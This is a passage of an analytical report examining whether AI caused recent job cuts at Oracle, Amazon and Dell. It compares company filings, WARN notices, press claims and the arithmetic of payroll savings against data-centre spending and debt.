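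According to the January notice in Washington, employees who transfer before their departure date are not laid off. The 16,000 is therefore the number of jobs affected, and the number of people laid off in that round should be lower. This matters for the ranking, but Amazon doesn't seem to have published how many employees transferred.

Internal moves are unlikely to change Amazon's ranking, however. Its total would fall below Dell's 11,000 only if about 6,300 people, or 39% of the 16,000, had found other roles at the company while many other teams were also cutting jobs.

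### Rounds since September

In January, Galetti told staff that Amazon did not plan to announce broad reductions every few months. The company has made three more rounds of corporate cuts since September, all much smaller than January's.

In early October, Amazon cut jobs in customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*. These cuts came in the same week as one of Amazon's big sales events. At the end of the month, Amazon cut about 250 jobs in devices and services, which Miller (2026), in *Amazon reportedly cutting hundreds more jobs*, counts as its second round in October.

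Gonzales's article of 23 October is a roundup of tech layoffs since January. It does not report new cuts at Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, though its headline, which ends "as Amazon, Meta, and Microsoft Cut Jobs", could be mistaken for news of a third round that month.

The latest round of cuts came on 1 December, during the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business. It affected teams working on books, the Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells to companies. GeekWire put the number of people affected at a few hundred, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) reported that Amazon gave no figure and described the cuts as a "relatively small number of roles".

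Amazon's November notice for 95 jobs in Washington was part of cuts the company had already announced, a spokesperson said. The first of these employees were due to leave on 7 December after at least 90 days' notice, so Amazon must have told them by 8 September, a month before the first October round. At least a few of the 95 therefore belong to a cut made before October, and adding all 95 to Amazon's total would probably count most of them twice.

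## How far AI explains the cuts

Of the three companies, Oracle has tied its job cuts to AI most directly. It told investors in June 2026 that its use of AI had already reduced its workforce. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in 2025 that AI would reduce the workforce at Amazon, but a few months later he denied that it was the reason for that October's cuts. Dell gives other reasons for its smaller workforce.

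None of the three companies seems to have published the number of jobs that AI replaced. Their statements also mix cuts where AI now does the work with cuts less directly tied to AI. For example, Bloomberg's report on Oracle's plans in March described cuts to roles the company expected to shrink because of AI, according to the abstract of Ford's article. When a company cuts a job because it expects AI to do the work later, that expectation may be wrong, and the remaining staff have to do the work in the meantime.

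### The wording of Oracle's 10-K

Oracle gives AI as a reason for job cuts in two places in its 10-K for fiscal 2026, but explains the same restructuring in a third place without mentioning AI.

Oracle's statement linking AI to job cuts, which made the news, is in its risk factors, where companies warn investors about what could go wrong. Oracle first gives other reasons for adjusting its workforce, including new management, changes to its products and strategy, performance problems and acquisitions. It then says that the adoption of AI across its operations has "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Oracle introduces this with "In addition", presenting AI as one more cause without ranking it above the others. The rest of the passage covers the risks of restructuring, such as losing skilled people and damaging morale.

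The second mention is in Note 7 to the accounts, where Oracle describes the Fiscal 2026 Restructuring Plan as a way to carry out strategic measures and become more efficient, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". This is better evidence than the risk factor because Oracle ties AI to a particular plan, on which it booked $1.8 billion in one year. In the same note, Oracle attributes its previous plan, from fiscal 2024, to acquisitions and "certain other operational activities", and doesn't mention AI.

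In explaining the year's costs, Oracle attributes most of the plan's initiatives to its focus on developing, selling and delivering cloud products, and says it put some of the savings back into the cloud business. This explanation has a different emphasis from the AI one, but the two can overlap, since a team that builds cloud software may also use AI to write it.

Oracle doesn't say in any of these passages what share of the cuts AI accounts for, and both mentions of AI would be accurate whether AI had removed 200 jobs or 15,000. It doesn't name the functions or the AI systems involved, or state how much of the $1.8 billion went on jobs that AI affected. "Reductions" could even include posts that Oracle left empty after people resigned.

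Many headlines went further than Oracle did. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) described the filing as "explicitly" blaming AI. The headline of CXM's *Oracle Cut 21,000 Jobs Last Year* (2026) called AI "a big part of why", and TechSpot (2026) called it one of the major driving forces. The Reuters story in Cyprus Mail was closest to what Oracle wrote, describing the restructuring as "partly driven" by AI.

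"Blames AI" is fair for some of the job losses, but it is misleading next to the figure of 21,000 because most readers will assume that AI caused all of them. The 10-K gives no basis for calling AI "a big part" of the cause. If any cause in the filing deserves that description, it is the shift to cloud products.

Oracle's other statements are vaguer still. In its emails of 31 March, Oracle cited only "current business needs" and "broader organisational change", The Decoder reported. City AM's *Oracle chops headcount as AI reshapes Big Tech workforce* also quotes the second phrase. Oracle later told the BBC that it would keep balancing its resources and restructuring its development group as its cloud and AI businesses grow, according to TechRepublic. That statement describes AI as something Oracle sells rather than a replacement for its employees' work. It also covers only part of the cuts,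 since research and development accounts for a third of the net fall in headcount.

### Amazon's and Dell's explanations

Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* quotes Jassy's June 2025 memo to Amazon staff, in which he expected the company to "reduce our total corporate workforce as we get efficiency gains from using AI". His forecast covered the next few years, and he also expected Amazon to need more people in some other kinds of jobs.

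When Amazon announced 14,000 cuts that October, Beth Galetti described AI in her message as the most transformative technology since the internet. She argued that Amazon needed "fewer layers and more ownership" to move quickly. She presented AI as a reason for Amazon to move faster, but didn't claim that AI systems had taken over the 14,000 jobs.

Jassy was blunter on the company's earnings call two days later, saying the cuts were about culture and weren't really driven by money or by AI, "not right now at least". He said Amazon had grown so fast for several years that it had ended up with too many people and too many layers of management. In a message about the 16,000 cuts in January 2026, Galetti again said the aim was to remove layers and bureaucracy.

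Jassy's forecast doesn't contradict his denial, because the forecast covered several years and the denial only a single round of cuts. Amazon's January list of job cuts in Washington state included many middle and senior managers, which gives his denial some support. Still, he had a reason to play AI down, because employees who believe they are training their replacements are unlikely to be enthusiastic about adopting AI tools. A company that expects to need fewer people in three years may also find it easier to remove a layer of managers now.

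Tech.co nevertheless lists Amazon among companies that have replaced workers with AI. Its evidence is the June memo, which predicts future headcount and doesn't show that AI has already replaced anyone.

In its 10-K, Dell attributes its smaller workforce to cost discipline and modernisation. Modernisation could easily include AI tools, but Dell doesn't claim that they replaced its staff.

The timing of Dell's cuts also counts against AI as the main cause. Dell's headcount fell by about 10% in each of three successive years, starting in February 2023, when AI systems could do far less office work than they can now. If AI had been replacing workers on that scale, the cuts should have sped up as the systems improved. The steady rate looks more like the result of a budget target. AI could have contributed more in the third year while some other cause faded, but nothing Dell has published suggests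 this.

### The 47 database administrators

The most specific account of AI replacing workers at Oracle concerns 47 database administrators in Austin, Texas. AI systems reportedly took over most of their work, leaving three senior architects to supervise.

The Next Web credited this story to a Time report and warned that it couldn't verify the account from Oracle's own disclosures. On 12 March, almost three weeks before the layoff emails, the financial news site investingLive (2026) had published an earlier version based on a single unnamed source. The same article reported that Oracle had spent about eight months testing AI agents on database maintenance, tuning and backup checks. It also reported that a 12-person team that set up systems for large customers had lost their jobs, and that AI tools had cut some of that kind of work from six weeks to about six hours.

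Several of investingLive's other claims can be compared with what came out later, and they did badly.

| Claim on 12 March | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Oracle had publicly confirmed 20,000 to 30,000 cuts | Oracle had confirmed no number, and the range was TD Cowen's estimate |
| Total cuts could reach 45,000 | Headcount fell by a net 21,000 over the fiscal year |
| Some employees would get up to 18 months' salary | US severance stopped at 26 weeks' pay |
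| Some employees' shares would vest early | Laid-off employees lost their unvested shares |

IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoffs 2026* (2026) also reported that Oracle had not confirmed the cuts. The figure of 45,000 was an upper limit, so the lower outcome doesn't strictly disprove it. But a source with good inside knowledge should have been more accurate about severance.

In the article's example, a team goes from 47 people to three, a cut of 94%. The article gives the same percentage for the share of database problems that the AI systems could handle before anyone had to step in. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have calculated one number from the other. In that case, the example would illustrate what the software might do, not record what happened to a real team.

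The underlying idea is plausible. Oracle has sold a database with automatic tuning, patching and backups since 2018, so database administration is one of the first places it would try to save labour. Federal law doesn't require a layoff notice for 44 job cuts at one site, so the lack of a notice from Texas doesn't disprove the story either.

The Next Web also wrote that Oracle has described replacing whole teams of database administrators with AI agents, but it did not quote any such statement. Even if the details are right, the case accounts for 44 jobs, or about 0.2% of the net fall in Oracle's headcount.

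### Which jobs Oracle cut

If AI replaced a large share of Oracle's staff, the losses should be heaviest where AI does the most work, which is most likely programming. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said at a company conference in the spring that Oracle's AI models now write its code. Software developers and their managers did make up more than half of the March cuts in Seattle and 78% of those in Pleasanton, California.

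But those offices may just employ a lot of developers. Across the company, research and development shrank by 14%, about the same as the whole workforce, while sales and marketing shrank by 19%. General and administrative staff, whose finance and personnel work includes much routine paperwork, shrank by only about 8%. Replacement by AI would most naturally produce a different pattern, although AI can do parts of a salesperson's job too.

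A change in what Oracle sells explains the fall in sales staff at least as well. Revenue from cloud infrastructure, the rented computing capacity that AI developers buy, rose from $10.2 billion to $18.1 billion in fiscal 2026. This increase made up 79% of Oracle's total revenue growth. Revenue from new software licences fell by 9%. Meanwhile, future revenue under signed contracts rose from $138 billion to $638 billion, mainly because of some very large cloud contracts. A few very large deals need far fewer salespeople than thousands of ordinary licence sales. This explanation also fits Oracle's statement that most of the plan's initiatives served the cloud business.

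In that case, AI still contributed to the cuts, but by increasing customers' demand for computing capacity. The salespeople lost their jobs because Oracle's business changed, not because AI took over their work.

Oracle Health may be another example. The Next Web reported that TD Cowen estimated 8,000 to 10,000 job losses in this unit, formerly the health records company Cerner. That would be 38% to 48% of the net fall in Oracle's headcount. If the estimate is roughly right, a big part of the cuts came from shrinking a business that Oracle had bought four years earlier. Oracle lists "acquisitions" as one of the causes in its 10-K. However, TD Cowen's other numbers for Oracle were forecasts, and this one may be too.

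The cuts also spanned products, divisions and regions, according to CRN. Computer Weekly quoted a LinkedIn post in which a former principal staff engineer at Oracle said his laid-off friends were top performers who "just got caught up in a wave". Computer Weekly also found that the cuts had reached senior people in product development, security and regulatory compliance. A senior manager quoted by City AM listed senior engineers, architects and operations leaders among those laid off.

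These accounts suggest that managers had targets to meet, and fit less well with the idea that managers were looking for tasks AI could already do. But the accounts come from people who chose to post, and well-regarded senior staff may be the most likely to attract sympathetic posts. The annual reports show little change in the share of long-serving employees.

In Oracle's services group, spending on outside contractors rose as spending on employees fell. This suggests that people still did some of the work, which is evidence against replacement by AI in that group. There is no similar figure for the other groups. Oracle is still recruiting for AI and data centre roles, but these differ from most of the jobs it cut, so the hiring doesn't show whether AI replaced those workers.

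### What AI did to the work

A technical writer whom Oracle laid off after three decades said that in 2025 the company asked her team to document some of its workflows to train AI systems. A former Cerner employee whom Oracle also laid off said she too had to train AI systems on her work. Both believed they were helping to build their own replacements.

Their accounts of how well the systems worked are less favorable. The technical writer said that Oracle's internal chatbots produced poor text and saved no time. A laid-off software manager said that junior engineers used AI to write a lot of faulty code, which senior engineers had to spend time fixing. The former Cerner employee found AI helpful, but Oracle raised its expectations by more than AI helped, and she ended up working 60 to 80 hours a week.

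These accounts come from only a few of the thousands of people who lost their jobs, and people who have just been laid off have little reason to praise software that might replace them. The accounts are still useful because they describe a third possibility, besides AI doing the work or the work no longer being done. The remaining employees may be doing it, partly with AI and partly by working longer hours. Oracle could then truthfully say that it needed fewer people after adopting AI, even though the longer hours also helped make the cuts possible.

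Research on programmers gives a reason to expect this gap between AI's output and the number of workers a company can do without. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and fix what breaks, so writing code faster can leave them with more work.

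If each developer produces 180% more, a company can keep its output constant with 64% fewer developers, compared with 23% fewer if each produces 30% more.

Even the lower number is above the 14% fall in Oracle's research and development staff, so AI could in principle have made up for the whole loss. But this assumes that Oracle gets the same benefit as the programmers in the study, that research and development staff all do similar work, and that Oracle wanted no more software than before. The last assumption is doubtful because Oracle's revenue was growing by 17% a year. The study measured output, not employment, so it can show that cuts of this size were feasible but not that AI caused them.

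### New York's question about automation

New York is the only state with a year of answers from employers on whether technology contributed to their layoffs. Since March 2025, its WARN notice form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" as a contributing factor. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

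No employer had ticked it. By February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

Amazon was one of those employers, because it filed notices in New York for its October 2025 round of layoffs. Its answer matches what Jassy said on the earnings call.

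Oracle filed a notice for 62 job cuts in Westchester around the end of March, less than three months before it told investors that AI had reduced its workforce. It probably left the box for AI or automation blank, because Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote in mid-May that no notice had attributed layoffs to either. But the firm may not have checked the latest notices, since its count of "more than 160" companies was almost the same as the February number. The 62 cuts may also have had nothing to do with AI, even if others at Oracle did.

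A blank box is weak evidence that AI played no part in a layoff. New York added the question without changing the wording of the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer it. The form doesn't define automation, and employers may be unsure whether to tick the box when AI was only a minor factor. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Newsweek that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Ticking it also brings bad publicity and no benefit.

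Employers are much more willing to mention AI in public than in their New York notices. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts for which employers cited AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts it recorded, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). It counted 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The New York notices from 2025, which did not mention automation, cover most of those months.

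If AI had caused so many cuts nationwide, at least a few of the 162 employers in New York should have had a reason to tick the box. Either many of them withheld the information or companies attribute more cuts to AI in announcements than they would on an official form, and both are probably true to some extent. Challenger's figure also depends on what employers choose to report, so it could be growing because AI is replacing more workers, because employers are more willing to say so, or because different companies are cutting jobs.

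Newer laws may provide better data on AI's role in layoffs. Connecticut has required employers since October to state in WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, Giella reported. California's governor signed a law on 30 September that requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The law leaves the existing notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). It takes effect in July 2027, and the state must publish a quarterly summary of such layoffs. Oracle's March round included 702 jobs in California, so the company would have to disclose whether AI or other automation caused a similar round there after that date.

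New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce. In August its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

### Whether AI is an excuse

Critics suspect that companies cite AI because it sounds better than the real reason. Admitting that they hired too many people, or need the money for something else, would reveal a mistake or a weakness, whereas citing AI makes them look modern and efficient.

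Oracle has an unusually strong motive to attribute its job cuts to AI because it sells AI. Showing that AI lets it run its own business with 13% fewer employees would help advertise its products. Oracle also urgently needed cash to build data centres, which would have given it a reason to cut jobs even if AI tools had never improved. It has given no figures that would allow its claim to be checked.

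Forrester's *What Oracle’s Layoffs Really Signal For B2B Marketing, Sales, And Revenue Operations* similarly argues that Oracle "isn't cutting jobs because AI suddenly works" and that the economics have changed instead. It says companies now have to make decisions faster and on a larger scale, and are removing the roles that don't fit. The Stack noted that the March emails went out three weeks after Oracle's chief executive told investors about its "hyper-growth". This makes weak demand an unlikely explanation for the cuts overall, but is compatible with both replacement by AI and a need for cash.

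The suspicion that AI is an excuse for the cuts fits Oracle much better than Amazon or Dell. Jassy denied that AI was behind Amazon's October cuts, even though it would have been a convenient explanation at the time, and Dell's 10-K doesn't cite AI as a reason for its cuts. Even Oracle used the explanation sparingly. It left AI out of its emails to employees, declined to comment on the March layoffs and didn't respond to Reuters when its 10-K came out. The 10-K gives the explanation in the middle of a long list of risks, whereas a company looking for a flattering excuse would normally put it in a press release.

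The main reply to the critics is that Oracle could face action from the Securities and Exchange Commission and lawsuits from shareholders if its 10-K misled investors about something important. The Next Web made this argument in June, writing that Oracle's lawyers must be comfortable telling regulators what most chief executives only imply.

Oracle's statement is a good reason to believe that AI removed some jobs there, because the company wrote that the reductions had already happened, and a false claim about the past is harder to excuse than a wrong forecast. Oracle made a related claim in the notes to its accounts, which its auditors review.

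Oracle took little legal risk by saying that AI had led to job reductions, because it didn't say how many. A shareholder would struggle to show that AI had led to none anywhere in a company of 141,000 people. Lawyers also have a reason to include such a sentence even if the effect is small, because shareholders sometimes sue a company for leaving out a risk, or for describing it as only possible when it has already happened, but rarely sue over a warning that turns out to be too broad. An exact number of jobs replaced by AI would have been much riskier to state, but also much better evidence.

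## Whether the cuts pay for data centres

Companies could also cut jobs to help pay for AI, even if AI does none of the work. Data centres require heavy spending before they earn anything, and a company can free some of the money by shrinking its payroll. Constellation Research took this view of Oracle's March layoffs, writing that the company was "clearly choosing GPUs over people".

If AI is replacing people, the losses should be heaviest in work that AI does well, whether or not the company is short of money, and that work should still get done. If companies are instead cutting jobs to free cash for data centres, the cuts should come when money is tight and should reach teams that AI can't replace, whose work may stop. The people building the data centres should be the safest. The Next Web reported in June that Oracle had largely spared its cloud infrastructure and AI teams and had expanded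 some of them, although later LinkedIn posts described cuts in cloud infrastructure too.

Saying that the cuts "pay for" data centres can only mean that Oracle would have kept more people if it had been building fewer, since nobody can trace one person's salary to one server.

### Oracle's cash

Oracle's capital expenditure more than doubled to $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, according to its 10-K. The last column below comes from Oracle's September results, and the May 2025 debt figure comes from *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt* (Gerut, 2026).

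| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $20.8 billion | $32.0 billion | $23.1 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $21.2 billion | $55.7 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$0.4 billion | −$23.7 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Debt at the end of the period | $92.6 billion | $129.5 billion | $125.3 billion |

Oracle covered the gap mainly by borrowing. It issued $43 billion of senior notes in fiscal 2026. It also raised about $5 billion from preferred stock and $4.9 billion from selling investments, mostly its stake in the chip designer Ampere. In the following quarter it sold $20 billion of new shares.

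Customers prepaid $11.4 billion for computing capacity in the summer quarter. Without that money, free cash flow would have been about minus $16.8 billion.

Oracle plans to spend still more in fiscal 2027, forecasting $90 billion to $95 billion, according to PPC Land. The Next Web put Oracle's own share at roughly $70 billion, with customers repaying the rest. By the end of August, Oracle had spent $18.0 billion after prepayments and supplier financing, about a quarter of the $70 billion.

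The timing of the layoffs partly fits a need for cash. Oracle's free cash flow was at its worst between September 2025 and February 2026, when it totalled minus $21.5 billion, and the layoff emails went out a month later. But Oracle had started its restructuring plan by August 2025, when the quarterly shortfall was only $0.4 billion.

Oracle was not about to run out of money. It ended fiscal 2026 with $31.9 billion in cash and securities, $20.7 billion more than a year earlier, because it had raised money in advance for the next year's construction.

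### What 21,000 jobs save

Oracle doesn't publish the full cost of an employee, meaning pay, benefits, taxes and other expenses that end when the job does. If it is $150,000 to $200,000 a year, the sum is:

21,000 jobs × $150,000 to $200,000 = $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion a year

That is 6% to 8% of Oracle's capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 and 4% to 6% of the $70 billion planned for fiscal 2027.

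The assumed cost per person seems reasonable, and perhaps a little high. Oracle's expenses excluding stock pay, divided by its average headcount, come to about $107,000 a person in general and administrative work, $119,000 in services, $161,000 in research and development and $266,000 in sales and marketing. These averages include non-staff costs such as equipment and advertising. They exclude stock pay because Oracle pays it in shares, so cutting it frees no cash.

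SmarterArticles' blog post *Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026) uses a lower figure. Oracle's median employee received $94,740 in total compensation. For 21,000 people, that comes to about $2 billion a year, or less than 4% of Oracle's capital expenditure.

The savings visible in Oracle's accounts so far are closer to the lower figure. Between the summer quarters of 2025 and 2026, its expenses for sales and marketing, research and development, and administration fell by a combined $342 million, a rate of $1.4 billion a year. Those three groups lost 14,000 people in fiscal 2026, so the saving is about $98,000 a job. It could be higher, since some of the cuts came before summer 2025. Oracle's interest expense rose by $505 million between the same two quarters, which more than offset the $342 million saving.

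The cuts probably freed very little cash in fiscal 2026. If the 21,000 jobs had been gone for a third of the year on average, Oracle saved $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion but paid out $1.2 billion under the restructuring plan. The benefit comes in later years, provided that Oracle doesn't hire replacements.

The savings look more useful when compared with Oracle's $23.7 billion cash shortfall. A full year of them would have closed 13% to 18% of it, but Oracle would still have had to raise about $20 billion.

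### TD Cowen's estimate

TD Cowen estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs would free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow, according to BenefitsPRO and other outlets.

| Jobs cut | Cash freed | Implied saving per job |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $8 billion | $400,000 |
| 30,000 | $10 billion | $333,000 |
| 30,000 | $8 billion | $267,000 |

The estimate is hard to believe as a yearly payroll saving, because even the lowest of these figures matches Oracle's total spending per employee in sales and marketing, the most expensive of the four groups above.

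The press reports don't give the period that the $8 billion to $10 billion covers. If the bank meant two years of savings from 30,000 job cuts, that would be $133,000 to $167,000 per job per year, which is plausible. The bank may also have counted savings on offices and other costs. Anyone who quotes the number as annual payroll savings is probably overstating them by about half or more.

Capacity compared the estimate with the $156 billion in capital spending that TD Cowen thought Oracle's contract with OpenAI could require. The cash from the job cuts would cover 5% to 6% of that. If the savings recur every year, they would cover a larger share, because the $156 billion is a total for the contract.

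Oracle's AI customers contribute much more to its data centres than the job cuts do. Oracle said in June that these customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware, which reduced the capital it had to raise. Savings from the job cuts, at $4.2 billion a year, would take almost 18 years to reach that amount.

### Whether smaller savings could still matter to investors

SmarterArticles concludes from similar arithmetic that payroll cuts "cannot fund a buildout of that size". That is right, but Oracle may have made them to help it borrow. A company that needs to borrow tens of billions of dollars has to persuade lenders that it can keep up payments on the debt, and saving a few billion a year helps more with that than with paying for the buildout directly.

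The notes Oracle issued in fiscal 2026 carry an average interest rate of about 5.6%, which comes to roughly $2.4 billion in interest a year. Savings of $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion would cover that interest but would not repay any of the debt.

Lenders also compare debt with EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax and the falling value of assets. Euronext put Oracle's debt at about 4.3 times EBITDA, which implies EBITDA of about $30 billion. Adding the full savings would lower the ratio to 3.8 or 3.9, but the actual drop would be smaller because fiscal 2026 earnings already include part of the savings. A drop to 3.8 or 3.9 could plausibly affect Oracle's credit rating, even though the same money would pay for only a few weeks of construction.

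Oracle had good reason to care about its lenders when TD Cowen published the estimate. Its share price had roughly halved since September 2025, bondholders had sued it over its disclosure of borrowing plans, and it had just announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion, according to Stocktwits' *Oracle Analyst Warns Of 30,000 Layoffs, Asset Sale*. Quinn reported in *Oracle Eyes Mass Layoffs to Fund Data Centre Push* that several US banks and equity investors had been reluctant to finance data centres linked to Oracle.

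Oracle's executives don't appear to have said that the job cuts were meant to pay for data centres or please lenders. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, said before the March layoffs that Oracle was committed to keeping an investment-grade credit rating, Gerut reported. He also expected Oracle to need less than the $100 billion of new money some analysts had forecast. Oracle comes closest to officially linking the two in its 10-K, where it says that investments, including in its newer cloud infrastructure, offset some of the savings from the restructuring plan. Those investments could include new staff as well as equipment.

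Oracle's dividends make it less convincing that the company cut jobs simply because it was short of cash. It paid shareholders $5.8 billion in fiscal 2026, more than the job cuts would save in a year even at $200,000 per job. Suspending the dividend would have freed more money, but it would also have alarmed shareholders when Oracle was about to sell them $20 billion of stock. Keeping the dividend while cutting jobs is consistent with trying to keep investors' support.

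If the job cuts were meant to reassure lenders, they had little success. In July, about two weeks after the press reported the fall in headcount, S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB-, one notch above junk. The agency said it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest and forecast a cash deficit of $42 billion, according to PPC Land. Savings from the job cuts would cover at most a tenth of that deficit.

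Other agencies were less severe. Moody's kept Oracle's rating two notches above junk on 2 November, with a negative outlook, according to *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Fitch confirmed an equivalent rating the same day with a stable outlook and called Oracle's financial flexibility ample, according to the same site's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026).

Bond investors were more worried than those two agencies. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) reports that insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 3% of the insured amount a year on 12 November, up from less than 0.6% a year earlier. Dubitsky has long predicted that Oracle will lose its investment-grade rating, so he is hardly neutral about the company, but the price of insurance is a market figure. It might have risen further without the job cuts, though there is no way to check.

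On 20 November Oracle said that its latest share and bond sales, together with planned supplier financing, had fully funded its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). A shortage of cash would be a weaker explanation for any large layoffs after that date, unless the financing plan already includes savings from them.

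### Amazon and Dell

The table applies the same assumed cost per job to all three companies. Amazon's row includes both of its large rounds of job cuts and uses the $220 billion in capital expenditure planned for 2026.

| | Jobs | Yearly saving | Capital expenditure | Saving as a share | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 21,000 | $3.2–4.2 billion | $55.7 billion | 6–8% | −$23.7 billion |
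| Amazon | 30,000 | $4.5–6.0 billion | about $220 billion | 2–3% | negative in 2026 (forecast) |
| Dell | 11,000 | $1.7–2.2 billion | $2.6 billion | 63–84% | $8.6 billion |

Amazon's corporate staff may well cost more than $200,000 each. Even at $300,000 each, the two rounds of cuts would save $9 billion, only 4% of planned capital expenditure.

The forecast for Amazon's cash flow comes from S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. Four of those six (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) were among the five largest job cutters in the September ranking. This is not strong evidence that spending on data centres led to the job cuts, because all four are very large employers, and large employers would fill the top of such a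 list in most years. Alphabet, Google's owner, is spending on the same scale and wasn't among the top companies in that ranking.

The evidence that Amazon cut jobs to free up cash is weaker than the evidence for Oracle. Andy Jassy said that money wasn't really behind the October 2025 cuts, and the January cuts included many managers, which fits his explanation. Amazon also made the first round before the two years covered by S&P's forecast. Saving 2% or 3% of the building budget would help, but Amazon could free up as much money by delaying a few data centres by some weeks.

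The explanation that job cuts pay for data centres doesn't fit Dell, which sells AI servers to the companies that build them and has no comparable building programme of its own. Dell's capital expenditure, including software development, fell slightly in fiscal 2026, from $2.65 billion to $2.63 billion. Cash from operations reached a record $11.2 billion, which left $8.6 billion after capital expenditure. Dell returned $7.5 billion to shareholders, including $6.0 billion in share buybacks. The savings from cutting 11,000 jobs would pay for about a third of those buybacks.

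Dell's cash from operations more than doubled from $4.5 billion the year before, but headcount fell by about 10% in both years. If the company were cutting jobs because it needed cash, the cuts should have slowed.

Dell might still have needed money for AI, because a server maker has to buy expensive chips before its customers pay for the finished machines. But its suppliers in effect financed all of the growth in its inventories and unpaid customer bills in fiscal 2026. Those grew by $11.0 billion, more than five times the likely savings on staff, while the amount Dell owed its suppliers grew by $12.8 billion.

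Thin profit margins may explain Dell's job cuts better. Dell makes a small profit on each AI server, and as sales of these servers grew, its gross margin fell from 22.2% of revenue to 20.0%. Operating expenses fell further, from 15.7% of revenue to 12.8%, so operating margin still rose. A company moving into a lower-margin business has a lasting reason to hold down staff costs, however much cash it has. But AI servers' thin margins can't explain all of the three-year decline in headcount, because Dell shed 13,000 employees in fiscal 2024, when AI servers brought in only $1.9 billion of its $88.4 billion in revenue.
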